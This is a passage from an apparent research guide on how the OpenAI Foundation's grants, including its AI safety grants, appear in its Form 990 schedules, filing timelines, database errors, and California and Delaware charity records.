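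OpenAI's nonprofit gave the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, $333,333 in 2023 and the same amount in 2024, both for "Research to ensure AI Safety". The payments look like instalments of a three-year grant of $1 million. OpenAI's grants for 2022 totalled $363,333, enough to include a first instalment of the same size. But Duke University also received $333,333 in 2023 and is not in the 2024 list, so the 2022 money could have gone to Duke or to somebody else. The 2022 return would settle this, and ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page has the nonprofit's filings from 2016 to 2024. The 2024 return alone shows a grant of $333,333, with no sign that it may be part of a larger one.

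If line 18 is filled in properly, a reader can work out roughly how much cash left in a year:

cash paid = grants in Part IX + grants payable on 1 January − grants payable on 31 December

For the laboratory with the unconditional grant, that is 6 + 0 − 4, or $2 million. The calculation works only if the charity keeps unpaid grants out of line 17, its general accounts payable. OpenAI may not always have done so. Its nonprofit reported about $1.5 million on line 17 at the end of 2023, and its total liabilities had been only $160,000 a year earlier.

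This will strongly affect how the return shows the $1 billion of approvals that TMTPost reported, of which the Foundation had paid only part. If most of the awards are unconditional, the grant total for 2026 should be around a billion dollars or more, with a large balance in line 18. If most are conditional, the total could be several hundred million, and the rest would not appear in the return. Neither result would show that the Foundation had broken its promise.

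The 2025 figures are much easier to match. Slashdot puts the return's total at about $41 million, almost the same as the People-First AI Fund's December awards, so the nonprofit's other grants that year probably totaled less than $1 million.

### Schedule I

Schedule I lists every US organization or government body that received more than $5,000 from the charity during the year. The threshold hardly matters for the Foundation, whose People-First grants of December 2025 averaged about $195,000. Each recipient gets a row with eight columns. This is the complete entry for the nonprofit's largest grant of 2024:

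| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| (a) Name and address | Meridian Prime Inc, 68 3rd Street Suite 30, Brooklyn, NY 11231 |
| (b) Employer identification number (EIN) | 87-3119171 |
| (c) Tax code section | 501(c)(3) |
| (d) Cash grant | 1,000,000 |
| (e) Noncash assistance | 0 |
| (f) Method of valuation | (blank) |
| (g) Description of noncash assistance | (blank) |
| (h) Purpose | AI Safety Fund |

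The purpose entry for a million-dollar grant to Meridian Prime is "AI Safety Fund". It doesn't show whether Meridian Prime did research itself or passed the money on, or over what period. Meridian Prime was most likely a regrantor, because the AI Safety Fund was set up in 2023 to pay outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group OpenAI helped to found, created the fund. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) gives the recipient as the Meridian Institute and adds that it has since disbanded. Nothing in the return connects the Meridian Institute to Meridian Prime.

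The best way to trace a grant recipient is by its EIN, a tax number that stays the same when the organization's name or address changes. Harvard has the same EIN as "Harvard College" in 2023 and "Harvard University" in 2024, as does the financial education charity Operation HOPE when its address moves from Atlanta to Los Angeles. A reader can use Meridian Prime's EIN to look up its own returns. If it passed money to US organizations, its Schedule I should list those that received more than the threshold. The schedule would not show whose money each one received, so a reader who found ten laboratories there could conclude only that OpenAI's million may have reached some of them.

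Other purpose entries are no more helpful. Fourteen of the 22 rows for 2024 list only "Superalignment Research Grant", with no project title or researcher's name, for grants of $102,000 to $950,000. The University of Michigan has two such rows, presumably for two projects. The entry for a $50,000 grant to Recidiviz, a nonprofit that works on criminal justice data, is "OpenAI Foundation Day Grant", which names an occasion rather than a purpose. Sorting the rows into safety grants and other grants requires outside information about most of them.

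Recipients need not be charities. Turnio PBC, a public benefit corporation in Denver, received $500,000 for "LLMs for Education/Health/Economics" (LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT). The totals at the foot of the table show 21 charities and government bodies plus one other organization, but they count Michigan twice, so the nonprofit funded 20 charities and Turnio.

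OpenAI had nothing to report in the three columns on noncash assistance in 2024, but they could become important. If the Foundation gave a university shares in the company, or computing credits that it had bought itself, it would report their value and the method of valuation there.

Part III of the schedule covers grants to individuals. It gives the type of grant, the number of recipients and the total, but no names. The Foundation's only entry for 2023 was "Research Grants for AI Systems", with one recipient and a total of $106,000. A fellowship program that paid $200,000 each to 50 independent safety researchers could appear as one row showing 50 recipients and $10 million. If the Foundation sent the same money through universities, the schedule would name the universities but still not the researchers.

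The schedule ends with a space for the charity to describe how it monitors its grants. For 2024, OpenAI wrote that it "may require" a written agreement and periodic reports, depending on the grantee, the type of grant and the amount. This description doesn't show whether any of the 2024 recipients had to report back.

### Schedule F

Schedule F covers money that goes abroad. A charity has to list each foreign organization that received more than $5,000 from it, and the table has a column headed "Name of organization", but in practice charities leave that column blank. OpenAI listed four grants to foreign organizations in 2023, two in Europe and two in East Asia, and named none of the recipients. This does not suggest concealment, because the IRS does not require charities to name foreign recipients. The usual justification for this policy is that publicity could endanger groups working under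 hostile governments.

The table gives each grant's region, amount and purpose, which was "AI Research" for all four. One of the East Asian rows is for only $2,000, below the threshold. It may be a second payment to the recipient of the $104,000 in the row above, but readers can't check because the table omits names. Grants to foreign individuals appear in a separate table, also without names, where OpenAI reported $38,046 to one person in East Asia for a "Democratic AI Inputs Grant".

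The notes at the end of the schedule can be more informative than the rows. OpenAI explained there that its foreign grants paid for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. The four "AI Research" grants therefore probably belonged to the same program as the "Democratic AI Inputs" grants on the domestic list.

The missing names are a problem for anyone tracing safety grants, because several well-known AI safety groups are in Britain. If the Foundation gave $10 million to a laboratory in London, the return might show only "Europe", "AI Research" and the amount. The reader would have to find the name in the Foundation's announcements or the laboratory's accounts. If the grant went to a British university through an American charity, however, Schedule I would name the charity.

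### Schedules R and O

Schedule R lists the organizations related to the charity. OpenAI's list grew from six entities in 2023 to thirteen in 2024, including subsidiaries in Ireland, Japan and Singapore. The schedule has columns for the charity's ownership percentage and its share of each entity's income and assets, but OpenAI left them blank in both years. It explained in a note that the for-profit entities had allocated no income or loss to the nonprofit in 2024.

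Part V of the schedule is more useful. The charity must report whether it had any of 19 kinds of dealings with its related organizations and give amounts for the larger ones. In 2023 OpenAI reported $2,426,005 for facilities that the nonprofit leased to one of the company's entities, $535,966 that the company reimbursed for expenses and $62,675 for shared employees. In 2024 it answered "Yes" to receiving services from related organizations, sharing facilities with them and receiving reimbursements from them, but gave no amounts, possibly because the transactions were too small to report.

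Part V could also help show where the Foundation got the cash for its 2025 grants. If the company gave it the money, the Foundation should answer "Yes" on the line for gifts from related organizations. Dividends and a sale of shares back to the company would each go on a different line.

Schedule O is a free-text section where a charity explains its answers to questions elsewhere on the form. OpenAI's 2024 Schedule O covers matters including its change of name, the audit committee's review of the return and Altman's pay from a related organization, but does not mention grants. Asked how it makes its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public, OpenAI answered, "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

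The Foundation could use this schedule to reconcile the grants it announced, approved and paid in 2026. One paragraph would clear up most of the confusion over timing, and the form already has room for it.

### What the return leaves out

The Foundation made its $25 billion commitment in October 2025, within the year covered by the latest return. But the commitment would not belong in "Grants payable", because it names no recipient and so creates no debt to anyone. The billion-dollar goal for 2026 will not itself appear either, because the return covers only grants that the Foundation has awarded and that its accounting rules count.

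**Rejected applications.** Form 990 does not require a charity to list the applicants it turned down. This hardly matters for most charities, but the Foundation controls a company that independent safety researchers may criticize. Readers would judge a list of twenty funded laboratories differently if they knew the Foundation had refused money to every applicant that had published damaging tests of OpenAI's models. There is no evidence that it has done this, but the form would not show it.

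Nonprofits describe their accomplishments in Part III of Form 990, but OpenAI's nonprofit used most of that space to describe the company's. Schedule I has no column for what a grant produced, so a reader who learns there that Berkeley received a superalignment grant has to look elsewhere for the papers.

As with Meridian Prime, the Foundation's return lists the regrantor but not the final recipients. If the Foundation comes to rely on regrantors because it cannot hire enough staff to assess small projects, its return will become less informative as its giving grows.

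**Staff time and computing.** The nonprofit reported one employee in 2024, its treasurer, who worked ten hours a week and received $12,933. Apart from that salary, running the grant program cost $3,800 in office expenses and $45,000 in depreciation. Most of the people who read the proposals and chose the recipients presumably worked for the company. The nonprofit's current and former directors and officers received $1,551,673 from related organizations that year. Form 990 leaves donated services out of a charity's revenue and expenses, so the totals omit the value of the company's help. They also omit computing credits that the company gives directly to researchers, though these can be worth a lot to a group that tests large models.

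OpenAI's own researchers work on alignment and test models before release, at the company's expense. The return describes some of this work but doesn't give its cost. The work falls outside the definition of a safety grant, so the missing cost doesn't distort a count of grants, but readers can't use the return to compare the Foundation's safety grants with the company's safety spending.

### Mittendorf's objection

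Brian Mittendorf argues that tax forms are a poor guide to OpenAI's charitable work, a more basic complaint than one about any missing item. In a story WTOP published, he raised both the financial question of whether the wealth goes to a charitable purpose and the question of "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity as they envisioned".

A food bank's expenses on Form 990 are a fair record of its work, because it buys food and hands it out. But OpenAI's nonprofit claims to serve humanity mainly by controlling a company that builds AI. Its 2024 return shows $7.8 million in expenses, in a year when its subsidiaries ran ChatGPT. Someone who saw only the financial figures would take it for a small research funder. Part III of the form has room for the larger claim, but OpenAI filled it with product launches and research papers, which the form cannot measure.

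Mittendorf is right about this, and better bookkeeping would not fix it, because accounting can't determine whether ChatGPT serves humanity. But his objection is much weaker for narrower questions, such as how much the Foundation gave to safety researchers, because Form 990 records grants fairly well. The form will also suit the Foundation better as its giving rises from a few million dollars a year to hundreds of millions.

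His point still complicates the narrower question somewhat, because the company can fund outside researchers too. Suppose the company now gives them $20 million a year, and next year the Foundation takes over the payments. The Foundation's return would show $20 million in new safety grants, but the researchers would have no more money than before. A rise in the Foundation's grants is good evidence of more safety funding only if the company's own support has not fallen, and the return cannot show whether it has.

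Form 990 requires a charity to state its mission every year, which creates a record that is hard to find elsewhere. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, by the nonprofit accountability scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, compares the wording of OpenAI's mission across years. In 2023 the mission was to build AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2024 it was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim noted the loss of "safely" and connected the change with OpenAI's move towards a profit-focused business. The whole sentence is new, so this was not another search-and-replace error. However, the 2024 description of programs still ends with a reference to "safe" AI, and a mission statement is weak evidence of how an organization behaves.

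The grant figures are stronger evidence. An officer signs the return under penalties of perjury, and the nonprofit's totals match its lists to the dollar, although an independent accountant only compiled or reviewed its 2024 financial statements and did not audit them. The lists are particularly useful for checking whether a claimed grant exists. If an American laboratory does not appear in the 2024 Schedule I, it received no more than $5,000 directly from the nonprofit in the grants recorded for that year, even if either of them announced a larger grant.

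## When the records become public, and how to get them

A grant that the OpenAI Foundation makes in January may not appear in a public tax return until almost two years later. Most of that delay comes from the filing rules, and the IRS and the websites that copy its data can add months more. Federal law requires the Foundation to give a copy of the return to anyone who asks, so people don't have to wait for the websites.

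### The federal calendar

Form 990 is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after a charity's year ends. The Foundation's year ends on 31 December, so its return is due on 15 May. If it sends the IRS an extension request, Form 8868, by then, it automatically gets another six months, until 15 November. When either date falls on a weekend, the charity has until the next working day.

Suppose the Foundation pays one safety grant on 2 January 2026 and another on 31 December 2026, and records each when it pays. Both belong in the return for 2026, but the waits are very different:

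| Foundation files the 2026 return on | Wait for the 2 January grant | Wait for the 31 December grant |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2027 (no extension) | about 16 months | about 4 months |
| 15 November 2027 (with extension) | about 22 months | about 10 months |

If the nonprofit spreads its grants evenly over the year and uses the extension, the average wait is about 16 and a half months. A third grant paid on 4 January 2027, four days after the second, would go into the 2027 return, which may not be filed until 15 November 2028.

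Grants paid in instalments can take even longer to become public. If the Foundation awards a laboratory $6 million in June 2026, with a conditional payment in each of three years, the last $2 million belongs in the 2028 return. With the extension, that return is due in November 2029, almost three and a half years after the award.

OpenAI's nonprofit has tended to file its returns on the last day allowed. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* gives 15 November 2019 as the filing date of the 2018 return. OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), a schedule from the 2021 return, has a submission date of 15 November 2022. Altman signed the 2024 return on Monday 17 November 2025, which was the last day allowed because the 15th was a Saturday.

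Two older OpenAI returns have even later signatures. An officer signed *Form 990* (2017), which covers 2016, on 11 December 2017, and *Form 990* (2019), which covers 2017, on 12 March 2019, almost four months after the extended deadline. These could be late returns or corrected versions of returns filed on time.

A late return would cost the Foundation very little. The IRS charges a large charity a little over $100 a day, up to roughly $60,000. A charity loses its tax exemption automatically only if it files nothing for three years in a row.

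### From the IRS to the websites

Charities must now file electronically, and the IRS releases the returns in batches. ProPublica copies them into its free database, Nonprofit Explorer, so a return can't appear there before the IRS releases it unless someone supplies a copy. The database's OpenAI page already listed the 2024 return in January 2026, at most about ten weeks after Altman signed it.

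Other sites can be much slower. According to the log in Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI*, the site added the 2021 return on 16 July 2023, eight months after OpenAI submitted it. But it had added the 2020 return only two weeks earlier, so it was probably working through a backlog. It added the 2022 return on 19 January 2024, about two months after the extended due date.

With an eight-month delay on top of the extension, the 2 January 2026 grant would appear online in July 2028, 30 months after the payment. A delay of about two months seems a better guess for a site that follows the IRS releases closely.

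Returns sometimes become public sooner. Ebrahim, writing for The Fletcher School, dates the release of the 2024 return to November 2025, the month Altman signed it. The New York Times reported on the 2025 return on 1 December 2026, 15 days after the extended due date. Slashdot quotes the Times as saying it had "obtained" the filing, which may have come from the IRS, the Foundation or somebody else.

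### What the lag did to the 2025 and 2026 figures

When the Foundation set its billion-dollar goal on 24 March 2026, its newest return covered 2024, as the Associated Press noted in a story WTOP carried. Anyone comparing the goal with actual giving had to use grant data that ended almost 15 months earlier, before the recapitalization. The best official figure was $7.6 million. The nonprofit had awarded about $41 million in 2025, but the return with that total did not become public for another eight months.

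Most of the $41 million was already public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported the awards on 3 December 2025, the day OpenAI announced them and 363 days before the press got the return. The return mainly confirmed what people knew about these grants, but a grant that the Foundation chose not to announce would not have been public until then.

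The same wait now applies to much larger sums. If TMTPost is right, the Foundation approved a billion dollars of grants between about April and early December 2026. With the extension, the official list of those grants could be due 11 to 19 months after the Foundation approved them.

### The other dates

The tax return is only one of several records with its own date. This table gives the dates for the Foundation's 2026 records and for the company's first mission report:

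| Record | Normal due date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware annual report of the nonprofit corporation | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Form 990 | 17 May 2027 | 15 November 2027 |
| California charity registration renewal | Mid-May 2027 | 15 November 2027 |
| Audited accounts, under California law | 30 September 2027 | 30 September 2027 |
| Mission report by OpenAI Group PBC to its stockholders | No fixed day | About 28 October 2027 |

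California's filing deadline follows the federal one. The renewal form that OpenAI filed for 2020 gives the deadline as four months and fifteen days after the end of the year, and the state honours IRS extensions. OpenAI also lists Delaware as a state that must receive a copy of its Form 990, which it can't send until the return is prepared.

California requires charities with at least $2 million in yearly revenue, not counting government grants, to make audited accounts available to the public within nine months of the year's end. The Foundation probably passed that threshold in 2025, since it needed tens of millions of dollars in new cash for its grants. If it did, anyone could have asked for its 2025 accounts from 30 September 2026 onward, two months before the Times published its story. Audited accounts would not normally name each grant recipient, but they should give total grants and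 a value for the stake.

The date for the mission report is an estimate based on the full two years that Delaware law allows, counted from 28 October 2025, when OpenAI announced the company's new form. The company's charter can set a shorter interval.

### Asking the Foundation for a copy

Section 6104 of the federal tax code lets anyone see a charity's returns without giving a reason. Someone who goes to the charity's main office during business hours should normally be able to read the return or get a copy the same day. If the request is in writing, including by email, the charity has 30 days to send a copy. It may charge postage and a copying fee no higher than the IRS's per-page rate.

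The right covers each annual return for three years from its due date, or from its filing date if that was later. In December 2026 the Foundation must therefore supply its returns for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The period for the 2022 return has probably just ended, although ProPublica still has that return.

The charity must also provide its original application for tax exemption, and the three-year limit does not apply to it. The application normally includes the charter and bylaws the organization had when it applied. OpenAI's nonprofit releases its governing documents only where the law requires it, so its application may be the easiest way to see the early versions. A charity can remove donors' names from the records it provides, but not the names of the American organizations it funds.

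A good request gives the Foundation's name, its EIN (81-0861541) and the tax year, and asks for the complete Form 990 "with all schedules". Otherwise, the requester might receive only the twelve core pages, without the grant list. The 2024 return gives an address at 1455 3rd Street in San Francisco, but the nonprofit has moved before, so it's worth checking the newest return first.

The right to a copy begins when the charity files its return. If someone asks for the 2026 return in June 2027, the Foundation will have nothing to send yet if it has taken the extension. If it files on 15 November 2027 and receives an emailed request that day, it must send the copy by 15 December, which could easily be before the return appears on ProPublica.

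A charity doesn't have to send copies of a return if an exact version is free to download from its own website or from another site that keeps a database of such returns. It must still let people read the return at its office, and it has seven days to tell anyone who requests a copy in writing where to find it online. Once Nonprofit Explorer has the complete return, the Foundation can probably send a link instead of a copy, so a written request is most useful in the first weeks after filing.

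A charity can also ignore requests that are part of a harassment campaign, meaning a coordinated effort to disrupt its work, but it has to ask the IRS to confirm that there is one. A reporter's request for one return doesn't count as a campaign, but hundreds of identical letters might, so a coalition like Eyes on OpenAI would do better to send one request and share the copy.

### If the Foundation refuses

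The person responsible for refusing to provide a return faces a penalty of $20 a day, up to $10,000 per return, before adjustments for inflation. A wilful refusal can add $5,000. These amounts are trivial next to the Foundation's wealth, but they might still deter an officer who would have to pay them personally.

A requester who gets no reply should first write again, citing section 6104(d) and the date of the original request, because ignored emails have often gone to the wrong person. If that fails, the requester can file a complaint with the IRS on Form 13909 or request copies on Form 4506-A, though neither is quick. A lawsuit is unlikely to help, because a federal court in New York has held that private requesters have no right to enforce the statute. The fastest fallback may be California's registry of charities, which also receives a copy of the return.

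### Errors in the databases

A search for OpenAI's grants often leads to a site that has reprocessed the data, so many people will never see the return itself. These sites are useful for finding names, but several get the form or the year wrong.

Grantable, a site for people seeking grants, wrongly describes OpenAI's 2024 return as a Form 990-PF, the form for private foundations. The year, the $7.6 million total and the count of 22 grants are correct, but the label would lead a reader to think that the payout rule for private foundations applies to OpenAI's nonprofit. The page also has rows from that form for "Qualifying Distributions" and "Distributable Amount", which are blank for every year. A reader who took the blanks for zeros could conclude that the nonprofit had broken the rule.

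Kindora, a similar site, gets both the form and the year wrong. It cites a "Form 990-PF, fiscal year 2025" for the 22 grants that OpenAI reported for 2024. The names and exact dollar amounts match the real return. Kindora seems to have used the year of filing instead of the year the return covers, and it likewise dates the 2023 grants to 2024.

This error would badly distort an account of safety funding. The 14 superalignment grants alone came to $4,927,000, and dating them to 2025 makes it look as though the nonprofit spent nearly $5 million on alignment in the year of the recapitalization. The real 2025 total was more than five times Kindora's, and almost all of it went to community groups. Someone who took the 2024 figure from the return and the 2025 figure from Kindora would count the same $7.6 million twice.

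Kindora's summary has other problems. It gives the median grant as $110,000, which matches the median for the 13 grants to American organizations in 2023, but the median for the 22 grants of 2024 is $215,000. Kindora also says OpenAI does not support individuals, but OpenAI reported grants to individuals and foreign organizations in 2023. Kindora's list omits these grants, which came to $432,046, or about 16 percent of that year's grant total.

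Sites can also fall behind or mix years on one page. Lucido Data still showed 2023 figures in May 2026. Cause IQ identifies the form correctly but puts 2023 finances next to 2022 pay data. ProPublica warns that its pages may lack amended returns, so even an accurate copy can be out of date.

News reports can mislead too. Fortune (2026) described the 2024 return as the last in which the company claimed tax-exempt status, but the nonprofit kept its exemption through the recapitalization and filed again for 2025. A reader who relied on the article might have stopped looking for new returns just as the grants became large. EconoTimes published the 2025 figures on 4 December 2026 without mentioning the tax return, so its readers had no document to check.

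The first page of a return has the form number in the top corner and, on line A, the first and last day of the year it covers. On the 2024 return, the line under the title also shows that the form is for organizations "except private foundations". People probably misdate returns because the officer usually signs and dates them in the year after the one they cover.

Kindora's list is still useful once its years are corrected. Under 2023 it shows two grants, $333,333 to Duke University and $30,000 to a San Francisco company called NYX Arts. Together they equal the $363,333 that OpenAI's nonprofit gave in 2022, so the Center for AI Safety, which received $333,333 in both 2023 and 2024, did not receive an earlier instalment in 2022. If those payments belong to a three-year grant of $1 million, the last one should be in the return for 2025.

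## Charity filings in California and Delaware

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation but files most of its state paperwork in California. California's charity law covers any organization that solicits donations, does business or holds charitable assets in the state, including corporations formed elsewhere. The Foundation has its office in San Francisco, so it must register with the state attorney general's Registry of Charities and Fundraisers. It must renew the registration every year and send a copy of its federal return, according to the attorney general's *Annual Registration Renewal*.

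In its original registration, OpenAI (2017) gave 7 January 2016 as the date it first received assets. New registrants must also send their articles of incorporation and bylaws, so the state file is another place to look for the nonprofit's founding documents.

### Finding the record

Anyone can use the Registry Search Tool. The safest way to find the nonprofit is by its registration number, 0253793, which appears on its renewal form for 2020. The record may still be under OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit's name until October 2025, because the Registry changes a name only after the charity writes in with supporting documents.

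1. Look up the organization and open its record.
2. In the Registrations section, select the registration number.
3. Open the Renewals tab and choose a filing.
4. Use the Documents tab for Form 990 and other uploads, or the Correspondence tab for official PDF copies and notices.

The record also shows a registration status, which describes only the charity's paperwork. Cause IQ listed the status as "Current" in February 2025. The Registry can change a charity's status from "Current" to "Current - Reporting Incomplete" if the charity sends an incomplete package.

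The Registry is useful for finding older returns, but it is rarely the first place a new one appears. A charity with a federal extension has to file with the IRS before it files with California, and the filing appears in the search tool only after the Registry accepts it. Processing takes longer in May and November, and November is when the nonprofit has usually filed its federal return. The Registry handled 60,615 renewals in the 2024–25 fiscal year, according to the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, and most filings still came on paper.

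While it moved to online filing, California also let all charities file renewals due between 7 January 2025 and 31 August 2026 at any time up to the end of that period. OpenAI therefore had nine more months to file its 2024 renewal, which was otherwise due in November 2025.

Charities will have to file online from 1 January 2027, according to the California Department of Justice's *Registry of Charities and Fundraisers Online Filing Service* (2026). The new system rejects forms with missing answers or attachments, and the department expects it to speed up processing. The Foundation's return for 2026 will be its first under these rules.

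### What the renewal form asks

The renewal form, RRF-1, is short. It asks for a few totals, such as revenue and assets, and then a series of yes-or-no questions about the year. No question asks whom the charity funded. The main ones ask whether the charity:

- had contracts, loans, leases or other financial transactions with its officers or directors, or with entities in which they had a financial interest
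- lost money or property to theft or misuse
- paid a fine, penalty or judgment
- received government funding
- had an independent audit
- held money restricted to particular purposes while its unrestricted funds were negative

The question about officers and directors is the most useful for grants. Suppose the Foundation gives $5 million to a start-up that tests AI models, and one of the Foundation's directors owns 10 percent of the start-up. The Foundation should have to answer "yes" in California, because the director has a financial interest in the recipient. The grant might not count as an insider transaction on Form 990, where the questions about companies cover only those more than 35 percent owned by insiders. The question on theft or misuse could also matter if a recipient stole grant money and the Foundation found out.

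A charity that answers "yes" to some of these questions must attach documents. For insider transactions, it must attach board minutes, which it would not otherwise have to publish. The charity can ask the Registry to keep the minutes confidential, and the Registry does so if it agrees that they contain confidential information. The same applies to police and insurance reports, letters from government agencies about fines, and proof of directors' insurance. The form and the copy of Form 990 become public once the Registry accepts them.

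The attorney general's office originally wanted the form to give it early warning of problems with a charity's finances. An old California Attorney General's *Instruction for Filing Annual Registration Renewal Fee Report* describes it as "designed to close the reporting delays" on such problems. The form can't give early warning now if a charity takes the federal extension, because the charity must submit the form and its federal return to the Registry together.

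### The California and federal filings for 2020

Under the California Department of Justice's *Text of Proposed Regulations*, a charity must send the Registry its Form 990 "in the same form as filed" with the IRS, so the grant lists in the two copies should be identical. However, California tells charities to leave out Schedule B, the list of large donors. The public version of the federal return normally shows the size of each large gift but not the donor's name. The federal copy is therefore the better source for tracing the nonprofit's $5 million of gifts in 2023.

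In its *Annual Registration Renewal Fee Report to Attorney General of California* for 2020, OpenAI disclosed that the nonprofit had contributed assets to OpenAI, L.P., its for-profit subsidiary, and that officers and a minority of directors held interests in the subsidiary. The questions about business transactions with insiders on that year's federal return did not bring this out, and OpenAI answered "No" to all three.

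The federal and California answers can both be correct, because the federal questions have minimum amounts and exceptions, while California asks about any financial interest. The federal return also mentions the transfer, as a contribution of assets, in a note on joint ventures that Siviq reproduces. The state form added the connection to the officers' and directors' own financial interests.

This question could matter more now. If any Foundation director owns OpenAI stock, and the Foundation sells shares back to the company or receives cash from it for grants, the next renewal form should disclose the transaction.

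### California's audit rule

California requires audited accounts from charities with at least $2 million in yearly revenue. An independent accountant must do the audit, and both the attorney general and the public can see the accounts, according to the California Attorney General's *Audit Requirements under the Nonprofit Integrity Act* (2004). Government grants count toward the $2 million unless the government requires an accounting of how the charity spent them.

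The same rule requires an audit committee that excludes the charity's staff, chief executive and chief financial officer. The attorney general's summary includes no ban on appointing a director who also sits on the board of a company the charity controls.

The threshold counts money coming in, so a charity can give away a lot without needing an audit. The nonprofit's returns show how this worked in practice:

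| Year | Gross receipts | Grants | Over California's audit threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3,481,784 | $10,250,005 | Yes |
| 2022 | $44,485 | $363,333 | No |
| 2023 | $5,363,248 | $2,641,712 | Yes, unless most of it was exempt government money |
| 2024 | $691,271 | $7,610,333 | No |

In 2024 the nonprofit gave away almost three times as much as in 2023, but only the 2023 accounts needed an audit. An audit threshold based on spending rather than income would make more sense for a charity funded by a large asset, since its grants can be far bigger than its income.

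Charities below the threshold that choose to have an audit must also disclose the audited accounts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California's Nonprofit Integrity Bill Signed into Law* (2004).

### Are there audited accounts for 2024 or 2025?

The nonprofit probably did not have a separate audit of its own finances for 2024. California did not require one, and the nonprofit's return lists only a compilation or review.

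The Foundation probably passed the audit threshold in 2025, so audited accounts for that year should exist and already be open to the public. The New York Times story on its 2025 finances relied on the tax return, so it doesn't show whether anyone has asked for the accounts.

The Registry may not have the audited accounts. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that charities must file them with the attorney general, and the National Council of Nonprofits also describes California's rule as a filing requirement. But the attorney general's list of documents for the yearly renewal includes only the RRF-1, the federal return and the fee, and the official summary of the audit rule says only that charities must make the accounts available for inspection.

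It is therefore better to ask the Foundation directly for its audited accounts. According to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, a California nonprofit over the threshold must provide these on request, but not the auditor's management letter, which often discusses weaknesses in the charity's controls. The request should specify "the audited financial statements for 2025, including all notes", because the notes are the part most likely to contain information about grants.

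### What the notes could show

Form 990 shows unpaid grants as a single total and leaves out conditional grants. Audited accounts normally show when unpaid grants are due, and large grantmakers often also disclose their conditional commitments.

Suppose the Foundation approves $1 billion of grants in 2026. It pays $400 million, owes another $350 million without conditions, and will pay the last $250 million only if the recipients meet certain requirements. Form 990 would show about $750 million in grants, including the $350 million still to be paid. The notes to the financial statements could disclose the other $250 million, which would let a reader reconcile the tax return with the $1 billion of approvals that TMTPost reported.

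Accounts must also disclose significant dealings with related parties. For the Foundation, these would include gifts from the company, sales of shares to the company and free use of the company's staff. Nonprofits must also explain how much of their money they could spend within the next year, which would be especially informative for the Foundation because so little of its wealth is in cash.

The state charity filings would not identify a safety grant, and even a breakdown by program might put all AI resilience work on one line. They are more useful for checking how much the Foundation has promised than for finding out what it has funded.

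The accounts could also cover much more than the Foundation. For 2020, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit had no separate audited accounts but was included in a consolidated audit, which combines a parent organization with the entities it controls. American accounting rules generally require a nonprofit to consolidate a business it controls. If the Foundation did this for 2025, its $41 million in grants would be a small item in accounts that also included the company's loss of about $39 billion. The accounts would show the company's assets and debts instead of listing the Foundation's stake as an investment.

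The public would learn a great deal about OpenAI from consolidated accounts, which gives the company a reason to prefer a separate audit of the Foundation. A separate audit would also be more useful to someone studying grants, though consolidated accounts could still help if they included a table with the Foundation's figures in their own column.

The accounts can also differ from the tax return without either being wrong. In 2018 the nonprofit's revenue was $49,968,631 on the return but $29,968,631 in the audited accounts, according to Siviq. The $20 million difference was a pledge that a donor made in 2017 and paid in 2018, according to OpenAI's *Schedule O*. The same thing can happen with grants the Foundation makes, so if the two totals differ, the reconciliation in Schedule D is worth reading before suspecting a missing grant.

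### Delaware and other states

Delaware requires much less. A nonprofit incorporated there files a short annual report with the state's Division of Corporations that lists its main office, its registered agent (the person or firm that receives legal papers for it), and the names and addresses of its directors. The report doesn't include financial statements or grants. It can still help show who controls the money, because the company is also a Delaware corporation that must list its directors, and readers can compare the two boards.

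Delaware also keeps the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and any amendments, such as the 2025 name change. It should receive a copy of Form 990, but unlike California, it has no searchable public registry of charities. The conditions that Delaware's attorney general attached to the recapitalization are separate from these routine filings.

Most states require a charity to register before it asks their residents for donations, and many then collect a copy of its Form 990. The Foundation gets most of its wealth from OpenAI, so it may have little reason to register in many states. The quickest way to check is Part VI, line 17 of its Form 990, which lists the states that must receive a copy.

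That list could grow if the Foundation starts a public fundraising campaign. It might do so to protect its status as a public charity, since many small gifts would raise its share of public support. Some states would then require audited accounts. Labyrinth's *Audit Requirement Thresholds* puts the threshold at $500,000 in yearly revenue in Arkansas and $1 million in contributions in Florida. The National Council of Nonprofits says charities must file the audited accounts in Arkansas, so registering there could put the Foundation's accounts in a state file even if California's Registry doesn't have them.

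### What the state files add

California's copy of Form 990 has the same grant list as the federal one, so the state file shouldn't contain any extra safety grants. Like the federal return, the state copy leaves out the names of foreign recipients.

The state file can help explain a grant that is already on the list, especially if a director has a stake in the recipient. According to the California Attorney General's *Charities*, the file also includes letters between the charity and the Registry, which the public can read through the search tool. If the Registry asked the Foundation to correct a return or explain a missing answer, those letters could be in the file. An IRS query about the same return would normally stay private.

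A state regulation also lets the attorney general require a charity to report any additional information the office needs to judge whether the charity is being run properly. The office could ask the Foundation for the names of its foreign grant recipients, or for a list of every grant it has approved but not yet paid. Reports to the Registry are generally public, but the Foundation could ask to keep such a list confidential.

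## What the attorneys general receive

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can learn things about the OpenAI Foundation that do not appear in its tax returns. Each has an agreement with OpenAI that provides for private meetings and advance notice of some major changes. But the agreements mostly concern who controls the company and reveal little about where the Foundation's money goes.

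### The power over charitable assets

California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charities and protecting their assets. The attorney general can investigate a charity, demand its documents and sue its directors.

In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

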